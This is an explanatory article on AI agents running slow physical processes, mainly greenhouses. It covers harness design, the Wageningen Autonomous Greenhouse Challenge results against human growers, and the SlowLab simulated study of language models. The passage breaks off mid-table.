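# Long-horizon autonomous operation of AI agents in simulated and real physical environments

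## What it means to run a physical process for weeks

In long-horizon autonomous operation, an AI agent (a program built around an AI model) runs a slow process for weeks or months without a human choosing its individual actions. The process may be a greenhouse, an irrigated field, the air and water of a sealed habitat, or a small shop that has to reorder its stock. In a greenhouse, for example, the agent measures the temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide of the air and raises the heating by a degree, but it takes weeks to see whether the change helped the crop.

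For decades, growers have used computers to hold greenhouses at a chosen temperature. The newer question is whether a general-purpose language model, with no special training for the crop or the building, can take over the decisions growers still make. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from simulators, often with few runs or inexpensive models, so any single result provides only limited evidence.

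### The agent loop

An agent is a program in which an AI model, rather than a human, repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result. If the model is a language model, each turn starts with software writing the latest sensor readings and the state of the equipment as text. The software sends this text to the model, along with the task and a list of permitted actions, in a request known as a model call. The model replies with an action in a fixed format. The software checks the reply, carries out the action, and stores the result with any notes the model has written.

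The surrounding software is called the harness. It supplies observations, tools, memory and limits, and carries out the agent's actions. The harness has to supply memory because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The model can also take only a limited amount of text into account in each call, called its context window. A long run exceeds this limit, so the harness drops older messages. Many agents therefore keep a notebook of text they write for themselves, which the harness includes in later calls.

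*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which agents run four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. Each model call contains the task, a catalogue of tools, a short digest of the current state, the six most recent turns in full, and a notebook of at most 2,000 characters, about a page. In July, the model has access to what the agent worked out in January only through the notebook, the digest or a new tool query. Coherence, meaning that the agent acts on consistent facts, goals and plans throughout the run, therefore depends on what the agent writes down as well as on how well the model reasons.

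Other harnesses divide the work. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) uses four language-model roles to manage a simulated wheat crop: one summarises the state of the field, one proposes an action, one revises the amount, and one later judges the result and passes its comments to the other three. *Mímir* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model less authority. The model proposes an amount of irrigation, a soil-water simulation calculates the effects, and a conventional program makes the final choice.

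The same model can perform differently in a different harness, so a score applies only to a particular combination of the two. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), a simulated business in which agents try to maximise their cash, two leading models took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse in the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex than in a minimal harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that harnesses are built on assumptions about what a model cannot do unaided, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve.

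### Set-points, direct control and physical work

In most of these systems, the AI chooses set-points, which are target values such as 20 °C at night, and a conventional controller operates the equipment to hold them. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart et al., 2020) describes a trial with this division of labour, which Wageningen University & Research ran in six greenhouse compartments at Bleiswijk in the Netherlands. Five teams sent their algorithms' set-points for heating, ventilation, lamps, screens, carbon dioxide and irrigation to a process computer, which operated the equipment. The interface exchanged set-points and measurements every five minutes. One team controlled the position of its windows directly, instead of giving the computer a temperature at which to open them.

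Neither kind of control includes handling the plants, so greenhouse staff pruned them, picked the tomatoes and measured the stems by hand, following instructions that the teams sent once a week. This work differs from an intervention, which is any human action that corrects, rescues or steers the agent during a run. A grower who overrules the agent's night temperature is intervening, but a worker who cuts leaves is not if they are following the agent's instructions. The Wageningen teams relied on manual work and also intervened, and Hemming and colleagues concluded that none of them had yet achieved fully autonomous control.

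The level of control also affects what a result can show. When a process computer holds the temperature, a good season is evidence that the agent chose suitable temperatures. It is only weak evidence that the agent could have held those temperatures itself, and no evidence that it could have run the greenhouse without staff.

### How a greenhouse differs from a desk

A coding agent can run a test and know within seconds whether a change worked. In the tomato trial, the teams took over control on 20 December 2019 and the first harvest came 55 days later, on 13 February 2020. At one exchange every five minutes, they had nearly 16,000 chances to change a setting before that harvest. In the meantime, an agent gets feedback mostly about the air, which responds quickly to heating, while the crop's production depends on the temperature over several days or a week. The delay is longer in *SlowLab*,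 where a crop occupies its compartment for 180 days and its profit is known only at the end, so a year allows about two rounds of learning.

Many actions are also irreversible. Stopping a crop in *SlowLab* destroys it, with no salvage value. Real tomato growers also make an irreversible decision near the end of a season, when they cut off each plant's growing tip so that the plant puts its resources into its existing fruit. The teams chose dates between 16 and 30 April. Cutting too early leaves nothing to pick in the last weeks, while cutting too late leaves fruit that will not ripen in time, as happened in two of the six compartments.

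Some steps in digital work are irreversible too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent restored from a saved state may repeat a payment it has already made. But mistakes in a physical process are much harder to undo. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of a damaged file, whereas a dry week affects a crop for the rest of the season.

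Measurements are partial and noisy. The Wageningen compartments produced a dense stream of climate data, but staff measured growth only once a week, on ten sample plants, and a laboratory analysed the drain water every fortnight. *SlowLab* hides the plant variety, the properties of the building and the prices, so the agent has to infer them from its own crops. A greenhouse also does not always reach the conditions an agent sets, so an agent that records its set-points as readings will hold false beliefs about the air. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019), an account of an earlier cucumber trial, gives the example of a carbon dioxide set-point of 800 parts per million, which the greenhouse does not reach on a sunny day when the vents are wide open to let out heat.

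Finally, the process continues while the agent does nothing. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares synchronous and real-time environments. In a synchronous environment, the normal case for coding and most computer use, the state stays the same until the model has finished reasoning and acted. In a real-time environment, the state advances at a fixed interval, whether or not the model has an action ready. The model may therefore finish reasoning about a state that has already changed, which the paper calls the stale state problem. In tests of small language models on the arcade games Frogger and Snake, a model with only synchronous training lost at least 97% of its reward under the heaviest time pressure.

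A greenhouse gives an agent more time to decide than Frogger does. Schneider and colleagues note that a real-time environment with a long enough interval becomes synchronous, and a controller that decides once a day has ample time for a model call. The greater danger in a slow process is that the agent stops acting because its harness crashes, its model provider has an outage, or it waits for something that will never happen. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that sent a question to the wrong colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for the answer. A greenhouse would have kept cooling or drying out during such a wait. A process computer that holds the last set-points offers some protection, but only while those set-points suit the weather.

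Simulators usually remove this danger. Zheng et al. (2025) observe in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* that many simulated environments stay frozen while the model computes, and they propose advancing the simulation by the time the model took. In *SlowLab*, the clock moves only when the agent issues a command to advance it. Dropped connections stopped seven attempts during the study, and Ding and Feng could rerun each from where it stopped, which is not possible in a real greenhouse.

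Other learned controllers face all of these difficulties too. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists long or unknown delays and strict safety constraints among the obstacles to deploying them, and notes that real systems are expensive or slow to run and rarely come with a good simulator.

Delay and noise make it hard to tell good management from luck, so a score should be compared with a baseline, meaning the score of a simpler method on the same task. Wheat grows to some extent without a manager, so Kaushik and colleagues include one run in which nobody waters or fertilises and another that follows a fixed schedule. Ding and Feng compare their agents with a numerical optimisation method and with a standard grower's setting that involves no experiments. In the Wageningen trials, experienced growers ran their own compartment.

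### Three meanings of "long"

A run can be long in calendar time, in simulated time or in the number of decisions, and the three come apart easily.

| Run | Period covered | Kind of time | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry tomatoes, Hemming and colleagues | 161 days of control | Calendar | Set-points every five minutes, crop instructions every week |
| *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng | 365 days | Simulated | About 30 to 42 model calls per year |
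| Wheat, Kaushik and colleagues | 241 days | Simulated | 964 model calls, four per day |

The *SlowLab* figure is an average. Each campaign ran two versions of the same year that shared their first day, and together they took 61 to 84 calls, depending on the model, or one call every nine to twelve simulated days. The wheat season is a third shorter but needed more than twenty times as many calls.

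Simulations can run much faster than real time, and some methods depend on that speed. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Kaushik and colleagues trained a baseline RL controller for about one million steps, which took 2 hours and 44 minutes on a single computer. At one step per simulated day, that is more than 4,000 growing seasons, far more than a real farm could provide. The usual weakness of such a controller is environmental shift, where the weather, site or equipment differs from the conditions it was trained for.

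The value of a simulated season depends on simulator validity, or how closely the simulator's behaviour matches the real process. The greenhouse and crop models at Wageningen are among the better tested, but they assume adequate water and nutrients. They also leave out pests and diseases, so an agent never encounters either, however many seasons it runs.

Equipment is also more likely to break down during a run that takes weeks of real time. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measures a task's horizon in actions, tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) or wall-clock time, and compares it with the context window, the lifetime of a software session, the time between human check-ins and the time between component failures. A year-long physical run may well outlast a pump or a sensor, however few decisions it contains, while a simulated year that finishes in an afternoon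 is unlikely to.

Researchers who study language-model agents mostly measure a task's horizon by counting decisions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines it as the number of sequential decisions or actions a task requires, and distinguishes this from how much text a model can read and whether a system remembers anything between sessions. METR, an evaluation organisation, uses "time horizon" differently, to mean the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Counting steps can mislead because a struggling agent takes more of them. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. They prefer to call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on retaining information, keeping track of dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions. A similar definition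 is the most useful one for physical processes, where a long-horizon task involves many dependent decisions over a long period, and early decisions affect what is possible later. Checking a thermometer every minute for a year would not qualify if no reading had any bearing on the next.

### Faults and repairs

Suppose that a two-month run has a 5% chance each day of a new fault, such as a stuck pump, a drifting sensor, or a date misread by the agent. If every fault is fatal, the probability of finishing all 60 days is 0.95^60, or about 5%.

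Now suppose that faults start as often as before, but the agent repairs half of the open faults each day, and only faults that last more than three days kill the crop. A fault survives three rounds of repair with probability 0.5^3, or 12.5%. A fatal fault therefore starts on 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.625% of days, and the crop survives the 60-day run with probability 0.99375^60, a little under 70%.

| Days on which a fault starts | Open faults repaired each day | Chance of surviving 60 days |
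|---|---|---|
| 5% | None, every fault fatal | 5% |
| 2.5% | None, every fault fatal | 22% |
| 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 50% | 69% |
| 5% | 80% | 98% |

Halving the number of faults helps much less than repairing half of them each day. To reach the same 69% only by being more careful, the agent would have to cut its faults to one eighth. Detecting and repairing faults can therefore matter more than avoiding them, if the process leaves time for repair. Faults that do harm slowly leave more time. For example, a crop may tolerate three days of poor ventilation but perhaps not three hours of frost.

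The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every fault has a new chance of repair each morning, independent of the day before. A real agent that has written a false statement in its notebook may reread it and believe it every morning. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together on digital tasks. In 72% of these runs, evidence against the error was present before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

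Those figures come only from failed runs, so they don't measure how often agents repair their mistakes and go on to succeed. The tasks were also far shorter than a growing season, and a language model did the annotation. Even so, the figures suggest that designers have to build in a repair rate of 50% a day. Wang and colleagues found two kinds of check that would have covered many of the errors. One is an independent judge that reads the neglected evidence, and the other is a routine that compares the agent's beliefs with the environment. In a greenhouse, that routine could be as simple as rereading the thermometer before relying on the notebook.

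## The Wageningen Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge

Wageningen's cucumber and tomato trials were the first two editions of its Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition sponsored by the internet company Tencent. International teams run 96 m² greenhouse compartments remotely. They may not enter during the season, so they depend on sensors, cameras and the greenhouse staff.

| Edition | Crop | Growing period | Who ran the compartments |
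|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cucumber | August to December 2018 | Five teams and a group of growers |
| Second | Cherry tomato | December 2019 to May 2020 | Five teams and a group of growers |
| Third | Lettuce, two crops in a row | 2022 | Five teams |
| Fourth | Dwarf tomato | September to November 2024 | Five teams and an algorithm by the organisers |
| Fifth | Not announced | Planned for 2026 | Not announced |

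Only the first two editions have a published comparison with human growers. The teams in those editions built special-purpose controllers for a single crop, so the results are evidence about how well such algorithms can run a greenhouse, but not about how well general-purpose language models can.

### Cucumbers in 2018

The first edition ran from 14 August to 7 December 2018. According to Hemming and colleagues, net profit counted for 50% of the score and sustainability for 20%, based on each team's use of energy, carbon dioxide, water and pesticide. A jury awarded the remaining 30% for the algorithm, based partly on its ability to work without manual corrections. The organisers revealed cucumber prices week by week so that the teams faced some of the uncertainty of a real market.

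Sonoma won the competition and was the only team to beat the growers. It made a profit of €24.78 per square metre, 17% more than the growers' €21.18. The other four teams made €20.03, €17.15, €15.10 and €7.38. These profits are high because they exclude the cost of the greenhouse and equipment, which was the same for everyone.

Sonoma's advantage came mainly from its lamps. The team assumed more light would mean more cucumbers, so it used as much artificial light as it could and adjusted the temperature and carbon dioxide to match. The growers used little artificial light at first, to prepare the plants for the darker autumn. For almost the whole season they produced more cucumber per unit of light than any team, and they lost the fewest young fruits, but their plants received less light. In simulations by Hemming and colleagues, the growers would have earned more with Sonoma's lighting and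 plant management.

It is unclear how much machine learning contributed to this win. Sonoma had designed a reinforcement learning system that would improve with experience, but the season was too short for that, and the team relied on a policy that experts had written by hand. A grower could use the team's main insight, that cheap electricity made extra light worthwhile, without any AI.

The last-placed team, deep_greens, had a good harvest in the first weeks, but its heating and electricity costs were high. In October its remote connection failed and its plants received very little water for several days. The harvest dropped and never recovered.

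### Six months of cherry tomatoes

The second edition was longer and harder. Staff moved the young tomato plants into the greenhouse on 16 December 2019, and the last harvest was on 29 May 2020. The price per kilogram now depended on the season and the fruit's sweetness, so a team could aim for a larger harvest or a sweeter one. Unlike in 2018, the organisers announced all the prices in advance. HortiDaily's *Can artificial intelligence outperform the greenhouse grower* reported that a jury again awarded 30% of the points for the AI approach. New Ag International (2020) reported that Automatoes won overall.

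All five teams made more profit than the growers, as the results from Hemming and colleagues show:

| Compartment | Income (€/m²) | Listed costs (€/m²) | Net profit (€/m²) | Heat (MJ/kg) | Electricity (kWh/kg) | Water (L/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatoes | 37.22 | 26.07 | 6.86 | 12.9 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| AiCU | 35.27 | 25.04 | 6.27 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| DIGILOG | 35.09 | 28.64 | 3.59 | 12.8 | 24.0 | 27.9 |
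| IUA.CAAS | 33.00 | 25.36 | 3.35 | 25.9 | 17.7 | 26.9 |
| The Automators | 36.73 | 29.58 | 3.19 | 25.3 | 19.9 | 25.9 |
| Growers | 35.56 | 29.38 | 3.10 | 33.0 | 19.0 | 27.4 |

Income minus the listed costs is larger than the net profit in every row, apparently because the listed costs leave out the young plants.

Two of the five teams, Automatoes and AiCU, made about twice as much as the growers. The other three made 9 to 49 cents per square metre more than the growers, which is less than €50 for a whole compartment over the season.

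The growers lost mainly on costs. Harvests ranged from 12.9 to 14.4 kg per square metre, and theirs was among the three largest. Their tomatoes were mostly less sweet and sold for less, but their income was still the third highest. Their greenhouse used two and a half times as much heat per kilogram of tomatoes as that of Automatoes. At the competition's price of 3 cents per kWh, the extra heat cost a little over €2 per square metre, more than half of the profit gap between the two teams. Automatoes used less heat even though its greenhouse was slightly warmer on average. It let the air become more humid and opened the windows less, so less warm air escaped.

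Near the end, the growers also doubled the number of stems to eight per square metre to get two more clusters of fruit from each stem. The competition charged 0.85 cents per stem per day for labour, so four extra stems for the last six weeks would cost about €1.40 per square metre. That is several times the margin by which the growers trailed the bottom three teams. The extra stems increased the harvest, but Hemming and colleagues found that they reduced the profit.

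Everyone struggled to control quality. Growers commonly expect saltier water at the roots to make tomatoes sweeter, but the trial found no such relationship for this variety. DIGILOG grew the sweetest fruit overall but lost the benefit by using the most electricity. Fruit from Automatoes and AiCU was only average in sweetness over the season but good early on, when prices were highest. The ranking also changed during the season. *Results Autonomous Greenhouses* (2020), the organisers' running log, lists the growers' tomatoes as the sweetest and best-flavoured at the latest harvest, on 26 March.

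None of the strategies was close to optimal in simulation. Hemming and colleagues fitted a model to each compartment and searched for the most profitable lighting schedule. Automatoes could have gained another €1.40 per square metre with slightly less light early in the season and more later, and AiCU could have gained €3.60. These amounts are rough because the model underestimated the harvest in the last two weeks and the search did not account for the interaction of light with temperature. Still, they suggest that lighting mattered more than fine adjustments to temperature or carbon dioxide, which offered only small gains.

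### How the controllers chose their set-points

Before the season, the teams could train their controllers in a simulated greenhouse that combined two models. KASPRO calculates the light, temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide inside the greenhouse from the weather and the control settings. INTKAM uses this climate to calculate the plants' hourly photosynthesis. It then subtracts the carbohydrates the plants need for maintenance and divides the rest among the roots, stems, leaves and fruit. Together, the models predict how changing a set-point today affects the harvest weeks later.

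Automatoes divided its decisions into three levels:

- The strategic level covered the number of stems, the pruning of leaves and the balance between temperature and light. It used past data, camera images, crop measurements and expert knowledge.
- The tactical level used the weather forecast to plan set-points for the next 24 hours.
- The operational level adjusted these set-points to the latest measurements and short-term forecast.

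The team used data-enabled predictive control to optimise the climate. This method uses records of earlier settings and measurements, without a physical model of the building, to predict how a greenhouse will respond. It then chooses the settings with the best predicted outcome over a fixed period ahead. A separate program timed irrigation based on sunlight and the water content of the material around the roots.

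Other teams used neural networks that forecast a series of measurements, or tried reinforcement learning. All of them combined these methods with fixed rules and expert advice. In the cucumber trial, Hemming and colleagues found no link between a team's profit and the number of extra sensors it installed. Sonoma's algorithm used only one of the team's extra sensors, which measured leaf wetness, while The Croperators installed the most extra sensors and finished behind the growers.

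### What people still did

In both editions, algorithms made most of the frequent climate decisions, while people made most of the slow decisions about the plants. In 2018, four of the five teams left crop decisions such as leaf pruning to experts. Expert rules also corrected extreme values chosen by the algorithms. In 2020, every team still had people involved in its decisions, according to Hemming and colleagues.

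Besides handling the plants, staff took weekly measurements that provided much of the algorithms' data on growth. Humans also remained responsible for managing pests and diseases. When small spots of fungus appeared in The Croperators' cucumbers in November 2018, the team was advised to lower the humidity. It switched off the misting system, opened the windows on both sides and heated the pipes to at least 40 °C, which sharply increased its energy use.

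The growers' compartment was partly automated. A climate computer held the growers' set-points, which they needed to adjust only occasionally. The competition therefore compared two ways of choosing set-points and managing plants, using the same equipment and the same kind of staff.

### Did AI beat the growers?

Hemming and colleagues conclude that all the teams controlling tomatoes "by AI outperformed the human reference growers". This correctly describes the profits, but it is weaker as a claim about AI in general.

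Each strategy was tested in one compartment for one season, so nobody knows how much profit would have varied between two compartments run the same way by the same team. If all six entrants were equally good and only luck decided their order, the growers would still finish last one time in six, as they did in 2020. The cucumber result is even weaker evidence, because under the same assumption at least one of the five teams would beat the growers five times in six. The large leads of Automatoes and AiCU are harder to attribute to luck than the small leads of the other three. But a team's result in one season was a poor guide to the next, since AiCU finished fifth of six on profit in 2018 and second in 2020.

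The teams also included crop experts. To isolate the algorithms' contribution, the organisers would have needed another compartment where the same experts worked without algorithms. The comparison may partly reflect the difference between a large team that studied one compartment for months and growers who worked in their usual way. The listed costs included greenhouse labour but not the teams' own working hours or software development.

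Finally, the teams knew exactly how the organisers would calculate profit. The growers' decision to double their stems makes sense if the goal is a large harvest, but not under this charge for labour. The prices also favoured heavy use of lamps. Electricity cost 4 to 8 cents per kWh in 2020, and Automatoes used at least 240 kWh per square metre. At the 20 to 30 cents that the organisers charged in 2024, this would have cost at least €48 per square metre, more than the team's entire income. Automatoes would no doubt have chosen a different strategy at those prices, but there is no way to know whether it would still have won.

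After the cucumber trial, Hemming and colleagues concluded that algorithms could compete with experienced growers and even outperform them, but needed to become more robust and work in a wider range of conditions. The tomato paper adds that better autonomous control would require automatic crop measurements and robots to handle the crop. The two trials support the narrower claim that teams of AI and crop specialists, working remotely, could run a greenhouse about as profitably as experienced growers, and sometimes much more so. Ding and Feng later tested the *SlowLab* simulator against data from the 2019–2020 season.

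### Locking the teams out

Later editions aimed to remove human help. Urban Ag News' *Full autonomous control of greenhouse lettuce production* (2021) described the goal of the third edition as a greenhouse "without human interference". Seventeen teams took part in that edition's 24-hour hackathon, according to HortiDaily's *Teams announced to participate in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, and five went on to grow lettuce. They grew two crops in a row, so they had a chance to learn from the first.

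The fourth edition, described by Maree, Zhang and colleagues in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (2025), allowed only one attempt. Staff planted the crop on 3 September 2024, and the teams could adjust their software until 15 September, after which they had no access to it. The algorithms controlled the climate and irrigation, decided when to move the pots further apart, and chose the harvest date, while staff moved the pots and picked the fruit. The organisers blocked all network traffic except the link to the greenhouse data and images, so no algorithm could consult an online language model.

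Profit depended on the value of each pot, its costs, the space it took up and the length of the season:

profit per m² per day = (gain per pot − cost per pot) × average pots per m² ÷ days

For the best algorithm, from team IDEAS, this gives (1.05 − 0.44) × 39.7 ÷ 70, or about €0.35. The published figure is €0.34, and the difference is due to rounding.

| Algorithm | Average pots per m² | Days | Profit (€/m² per day) | Human override |
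|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS | 39.7 | 70 | 0.34 | None |
| MuGrow | 33.1 | 70 | 0.18 | None |
| Trigger | 33.4 | 80 | 0.13 | Irrigation and harvest date |
| Organisers' algorithm | 25.3 | 74 | 0.13 | None |
| Agrifusion | 25.0 | 78 | 0.12 | None |
| Tomatonuts | 23.0 | 80 | 0.04 | Harvest date |

All six algorithms made a profit, and none crashed in more than two months of operation. Simple precautions, such as sending set-points for several days ahead, kept them running when data arrived late or connections dropped. This edition provides better evidence of autonomy than the earlier ones because nobody could correct a bad decision unnoticed.

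Two of the five teams nevertheless needed help. Trigger's algorithm decided when to irrigate by weighing some of the plants. Whenever staff spaced the plants out, the number of pots on the scale had to change, and this caused the algorithm to stop watering. The organisers let the team step in. Trigger later brought its harvest forward by hand as well, because its software measured the redness of the fruit in the camera images incorrectly. Tomatonuts also manually brought its harvest forward, by about ten days, because the team feared damage from whiteflies, which its algorithm had no data about. The competition deducted 10 cents per pot for interventions, but the profits in the table exclude this penalty. A single deduction would have reduced Tomatonuts' profit from €0.04 to about €0.01.

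All the algorithms also harvested too late. Maree and colleagues calculate that a harvest 5 to 11 days earlier would have raised profit by 17% for IDEAS and by 50% for MuGrow. Part of the reason may be deliberate caution, since plants with less than a third of their fruit ripe were worth nothing, while a few days' delay cost little. The other likely reason is that much of the lower fruit was hidden from the overhead camera.

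IDEAS won on profit mainly because it kept its plants close together until 20 October. By then they had grown into one another and were difficult for staff to move. Plants in several compartments had thin stems and yellow lower leaves, which a commercial grower would care about but the scoring did not penalise. The close spacing also explains most of the paper's main yield result, equivalent to 45 kg per square metre per year against about 30 kg for ordinary cherry tomatoes in lit greenhouses. The paper extrapolates the 45 kg from a single autumn crop and compares two different growing systems, so the result does not measure how well the algorithm performed.

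The fourth edition does not settle whether algorithms beat growers either. Wageningen promised a compartment run by growers in its announcement, *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge 4th edition*, but according to the published results, the organisers' own algorithm ran the sixth compartment. The fourth edition is therefore the clearest test of autonomy but lacks a comparison with growers, which is clearest in the editions where the algorithms had the most human help. Even in 2024, staff inspected the greenhouse regularly, repaired equipment and decided on pest control. Maree and colleagues write that a fully autonomous greenhouse would have to take over these checks too. They explain the algorithms' success by saying that algorithms do well when the goal is clearly defined.

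The organisers are more confident in public. Silke Hemming says on the competition's website, Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, that autonomous growing "works in practice". The organisers also announce a fifth edition for 2026 there, but in early September 2026 they were still telling readers to wait for more information. There is no sign so far that it has started or produced a result.

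## SlowLab, a year of simulated greenhouse experiments

A simulator can repeat a season hundreds of times, which the Wageningen contest could not do. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, October 2026) used this to test three inexpensive language models on 48 simulated greenhouse sites, under rules fixed beforehand. It is the most carefully controlled test of language models in a greenhouse so far. All three models performed about as well as a standard grower's setting and clearly worse than a conventional optimisation program.

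### One campaign

Each campaign gives an agent four compartments of 96 m² for 365 days. To plant a crop, the agent chooses a policy, which consists of six set-points:

| Set-point | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Day temperature | 18–26 °C |
| Night temperature | 15–22 °C, no higher than by day |
| Carbon dioxide | 400–1,200 parts per million |
| Lamps | 0–16 hours a day |
| Ventilation offset (degrees above target before the windows open) | 2–6 °C |
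| Humidity limit | 70–90% |

These set-points stay the same for the crop's 180 days. The agent can read sensors, advance the clock, start another crop or stop a running one, but it cannot adjust a growing crop. Each compartment needs two days of cleaning after a crop, and no crop may start after day 183. This leaves time for two full crops per compartment, or eight in total.

The hidden plant variety and building differ from site to site. For example, the variety's preferred temperatures may be up to 1.5 °C above or below the standard, and the roof may let in 75% to 88% of the light. Ding and Feng's abstract describes the prices as hidden too, but their detailed specification lists them as public.

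At the end of the year, the agent recommends one policy. A separate program then grows two simulated crops with it, one planted on 1 January and one on 2 July, in each of three weather years that the agent has never seen. The score is the average margin of these six crops:

score(p) = (1/6) × Σ M(p, y, d), summed over three years y and two planting dates d

M is the income from a crop grown under policy p minus the cost of its heat, electricity and carbon dioxide, in euros per square metre.

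The agent is scored only on this final recommendation, so its score doesn't fall if an experiment loses money or rise if a compartment is left empty. *SlowLab* therefore measures how well an agent learns from slow experiments, rather than how well it keeps a greenhouse profitable throughout the year.

The model's context contains its notebook, its last six turns and a single line for each older result. The agent can also look up every crop it has started and the margin of each finished one, so forgetting should do less harm here than in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that tests coherence over long runs. Other tools forecast the final result of a growing crop from its readings so far, or fit a statistical model to the finished crops. If an agent has nearly used up its allowance of text or model calls, the harness moves the clock to day 365 and accepts only a recommendation.

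In one campaign, the DeepSeek model planted two compartments with the same policy on the first day and left the other two empty. It read the sensors several times while it waited for the crops to finish on day 180. The two crops made €22.45 and €20.49 per square metre. Identical set-points can produce different results because the compartments differ in ways the agent cannot observe.

The agent then planted the two empty compartments, one with more light, heat and carbon dioxide and the other with less. The first lost €15.58 and the second made €8.79. At the end of the year, the agent recommended the policy it had chosen on the first day. It had grown only four of the eight possible crops, and its two new trials differed too much from the original policy to show much about whether small changes would improve it.

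### Results on 48 sites

Ding and Feng preregistered the study, meaning they fixed the sample size, statistical tests, prompts and code before the main run. Each model ran two campaigns on every site, 96 in total. The models also recommended a policy before doing any experiments, as a measure of their prior knowledge.

The table gives average scores in euros per square metre. The optimiser starts from the grower's setting, so its starting value is the score for that setting.

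| Method | Before experiments | After a year | Gain | Difference from optimiser (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 | 4.28 | – |
| GLM | 28.35 | 29.62 | 1.27 | −3.99 (−5.34 to −2.41) |
| Grower's setting, no experiments | 29.34 | 29.34 | – | −4.28 (−4.84 to −3.62) |
| MiMo | 26.85 | 28.90 | 2.05 | −4.71 (−6.39 to −3.23) |
| DeepSeek | 25.37 | 28.02 | 2.65 | −5.60 (−6.91 to −4.00) |

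The models' deficit is €380 to €540 per crop for a compartment of 96 m². After Ding and Feng corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the models differed significantly from the grower's setting, so a grower who did no experiments would have done about as well as an agent that experimented for a year. DeepSeek came closest to a significant difference, at €1.32 below the grower's setting.

The models fell behind for different reasons. DeepSeek's first recommendation was already about €4 worse than the grower's setting, which accounts for most of its deficit. GLM started only €1 below the grower's setting, but it gained €1.27 over its year of experiments, compared with €4.28 for the optimiser. All three models improved less than the optimiser, even though they started from worse settings and had more room to improve.

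The models' final policies used less lamp electricity than the optimiser's but much more heat. For each crop, they used 78 to 91 kWh of lamp electricity per square metre, compared with the optimiser's 116, and 147 to 160 kWh of heat, compared with 95.

Even the optimiser did not reach the highest possible profit. On eight of the test sites, Ding and Feng ran a long numerical search for the best possible policy, which an agent with one year and four compartments could not have done. The search found policies that beat the grower's setting by an average of €7.56. On these sites, the optimiser beat the grower's setting by €4.83, almost two thirds as much, while all three models did worse than the grower's setting. The true maximum may be higher, since repeated searches on two of the sites differed by €1.63 and €2.05.

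### How the optimiser works

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or money. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the problem as a "black box", in which the experimenter can try inputs and observe the results but does not know the formula connecting them.

The optimiser starts with a few trials and fits a statistical model to their results. Ding and Feng used a Gaussian process, the usual choice, which predicts the profit of every untried policy and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Predictions are high and fairly certain for policies close to a successful trial, but very uncertain for policies unlike any tried so far. The optimiser chooses its next trials by weighing high predicted profit against the chance of learning something new, then updates the model with the results.

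Ding and Feng's version also uses knowledge about greenhouses that the agents lacked. It starts from the grower's setting and searches only around the best policy found so far. At first, the search extends 35% of the permitted range in each direction, or 2.8 °C for the day temperature. At the end, the optimiser can recommend only a policy it has tried, so an overoptimistic prediction can't lead it to recommend an untested one.

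The statistical model also benefited from earlier tuning by Ding and Feng on 788 simulated crops from separate development sites, the equivalent of 118 years of campaigns. The tuning showed how strongly profit tends to respond to each set-point, and how to separate the effect of a policy from the effect of a good or bad season. A method with data from only the handful of crops in its own campaign would struggle to learn either. The tuning did not give the optimiser the best policy for a new site.

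This knowledge made a large difference. Ding and Feng had planned to use a plain optimiser without it, but in a pilot on eight sites that version finished €7.30 below the grower's setting. They replaced it because a method that does worse than running no experiments is a poor baseline. They made the change after seeing the pilot results but before any campaign on the test sites.

On the test sites, the models finished within about €1.30 of the grower's setting, whereas the plain optimiser finished about €7 below it on both the pilot and the development sites. The sites differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models' general knowledge was more useful than a numerical method that started from nothing. A fairer test, which Ding and Feng suggest as a next step, would give an agent the same starting policy as the optimiser.

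A weak baseline can distort results in the opposite direction. In *GreenLight-Gym*, van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma (2024) trained reinforcement learning controllers in a simulated greenhouse and compared them with fixed rules. The learned controllers made a profit, while the rules lost about €5 per square metre over 60 days. But the rules kept the lamps on for up to 18 hours a day at a high electricity price, and van Laatum and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the rules would have made a stronger baseline.

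### Why the models learned so little

Ding and Feng ran two versions of each campaign to test whether the agents used their measurements. In one version, the agent could read the sensors at any time, while in the other it learned a crop's totals only when the crop finished.

With full access, the models still ran the greenhouse as two batches. In 94% to 100% of these campaigns, they planted nothing new until the first batch had finished, so the readings taken while it grew could not influence the next planting. The rules allowed them to plant an empty compartment halfway through the first batch. The agents read a sensor channel only six to eight times on average before the second planting, and they stopped a running crop in one of 288 campaigns. In about half of the campaigns, an agent planted its later crops in the same compartments on the same days whether or not it had access to the sensors.

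It is tempting to blame the models' poor scores on this habit, but the second comparison gives little support for that. No method gained from access to the sensors:

| Method | Effect of sensor access (€/m²) | 95% interval |
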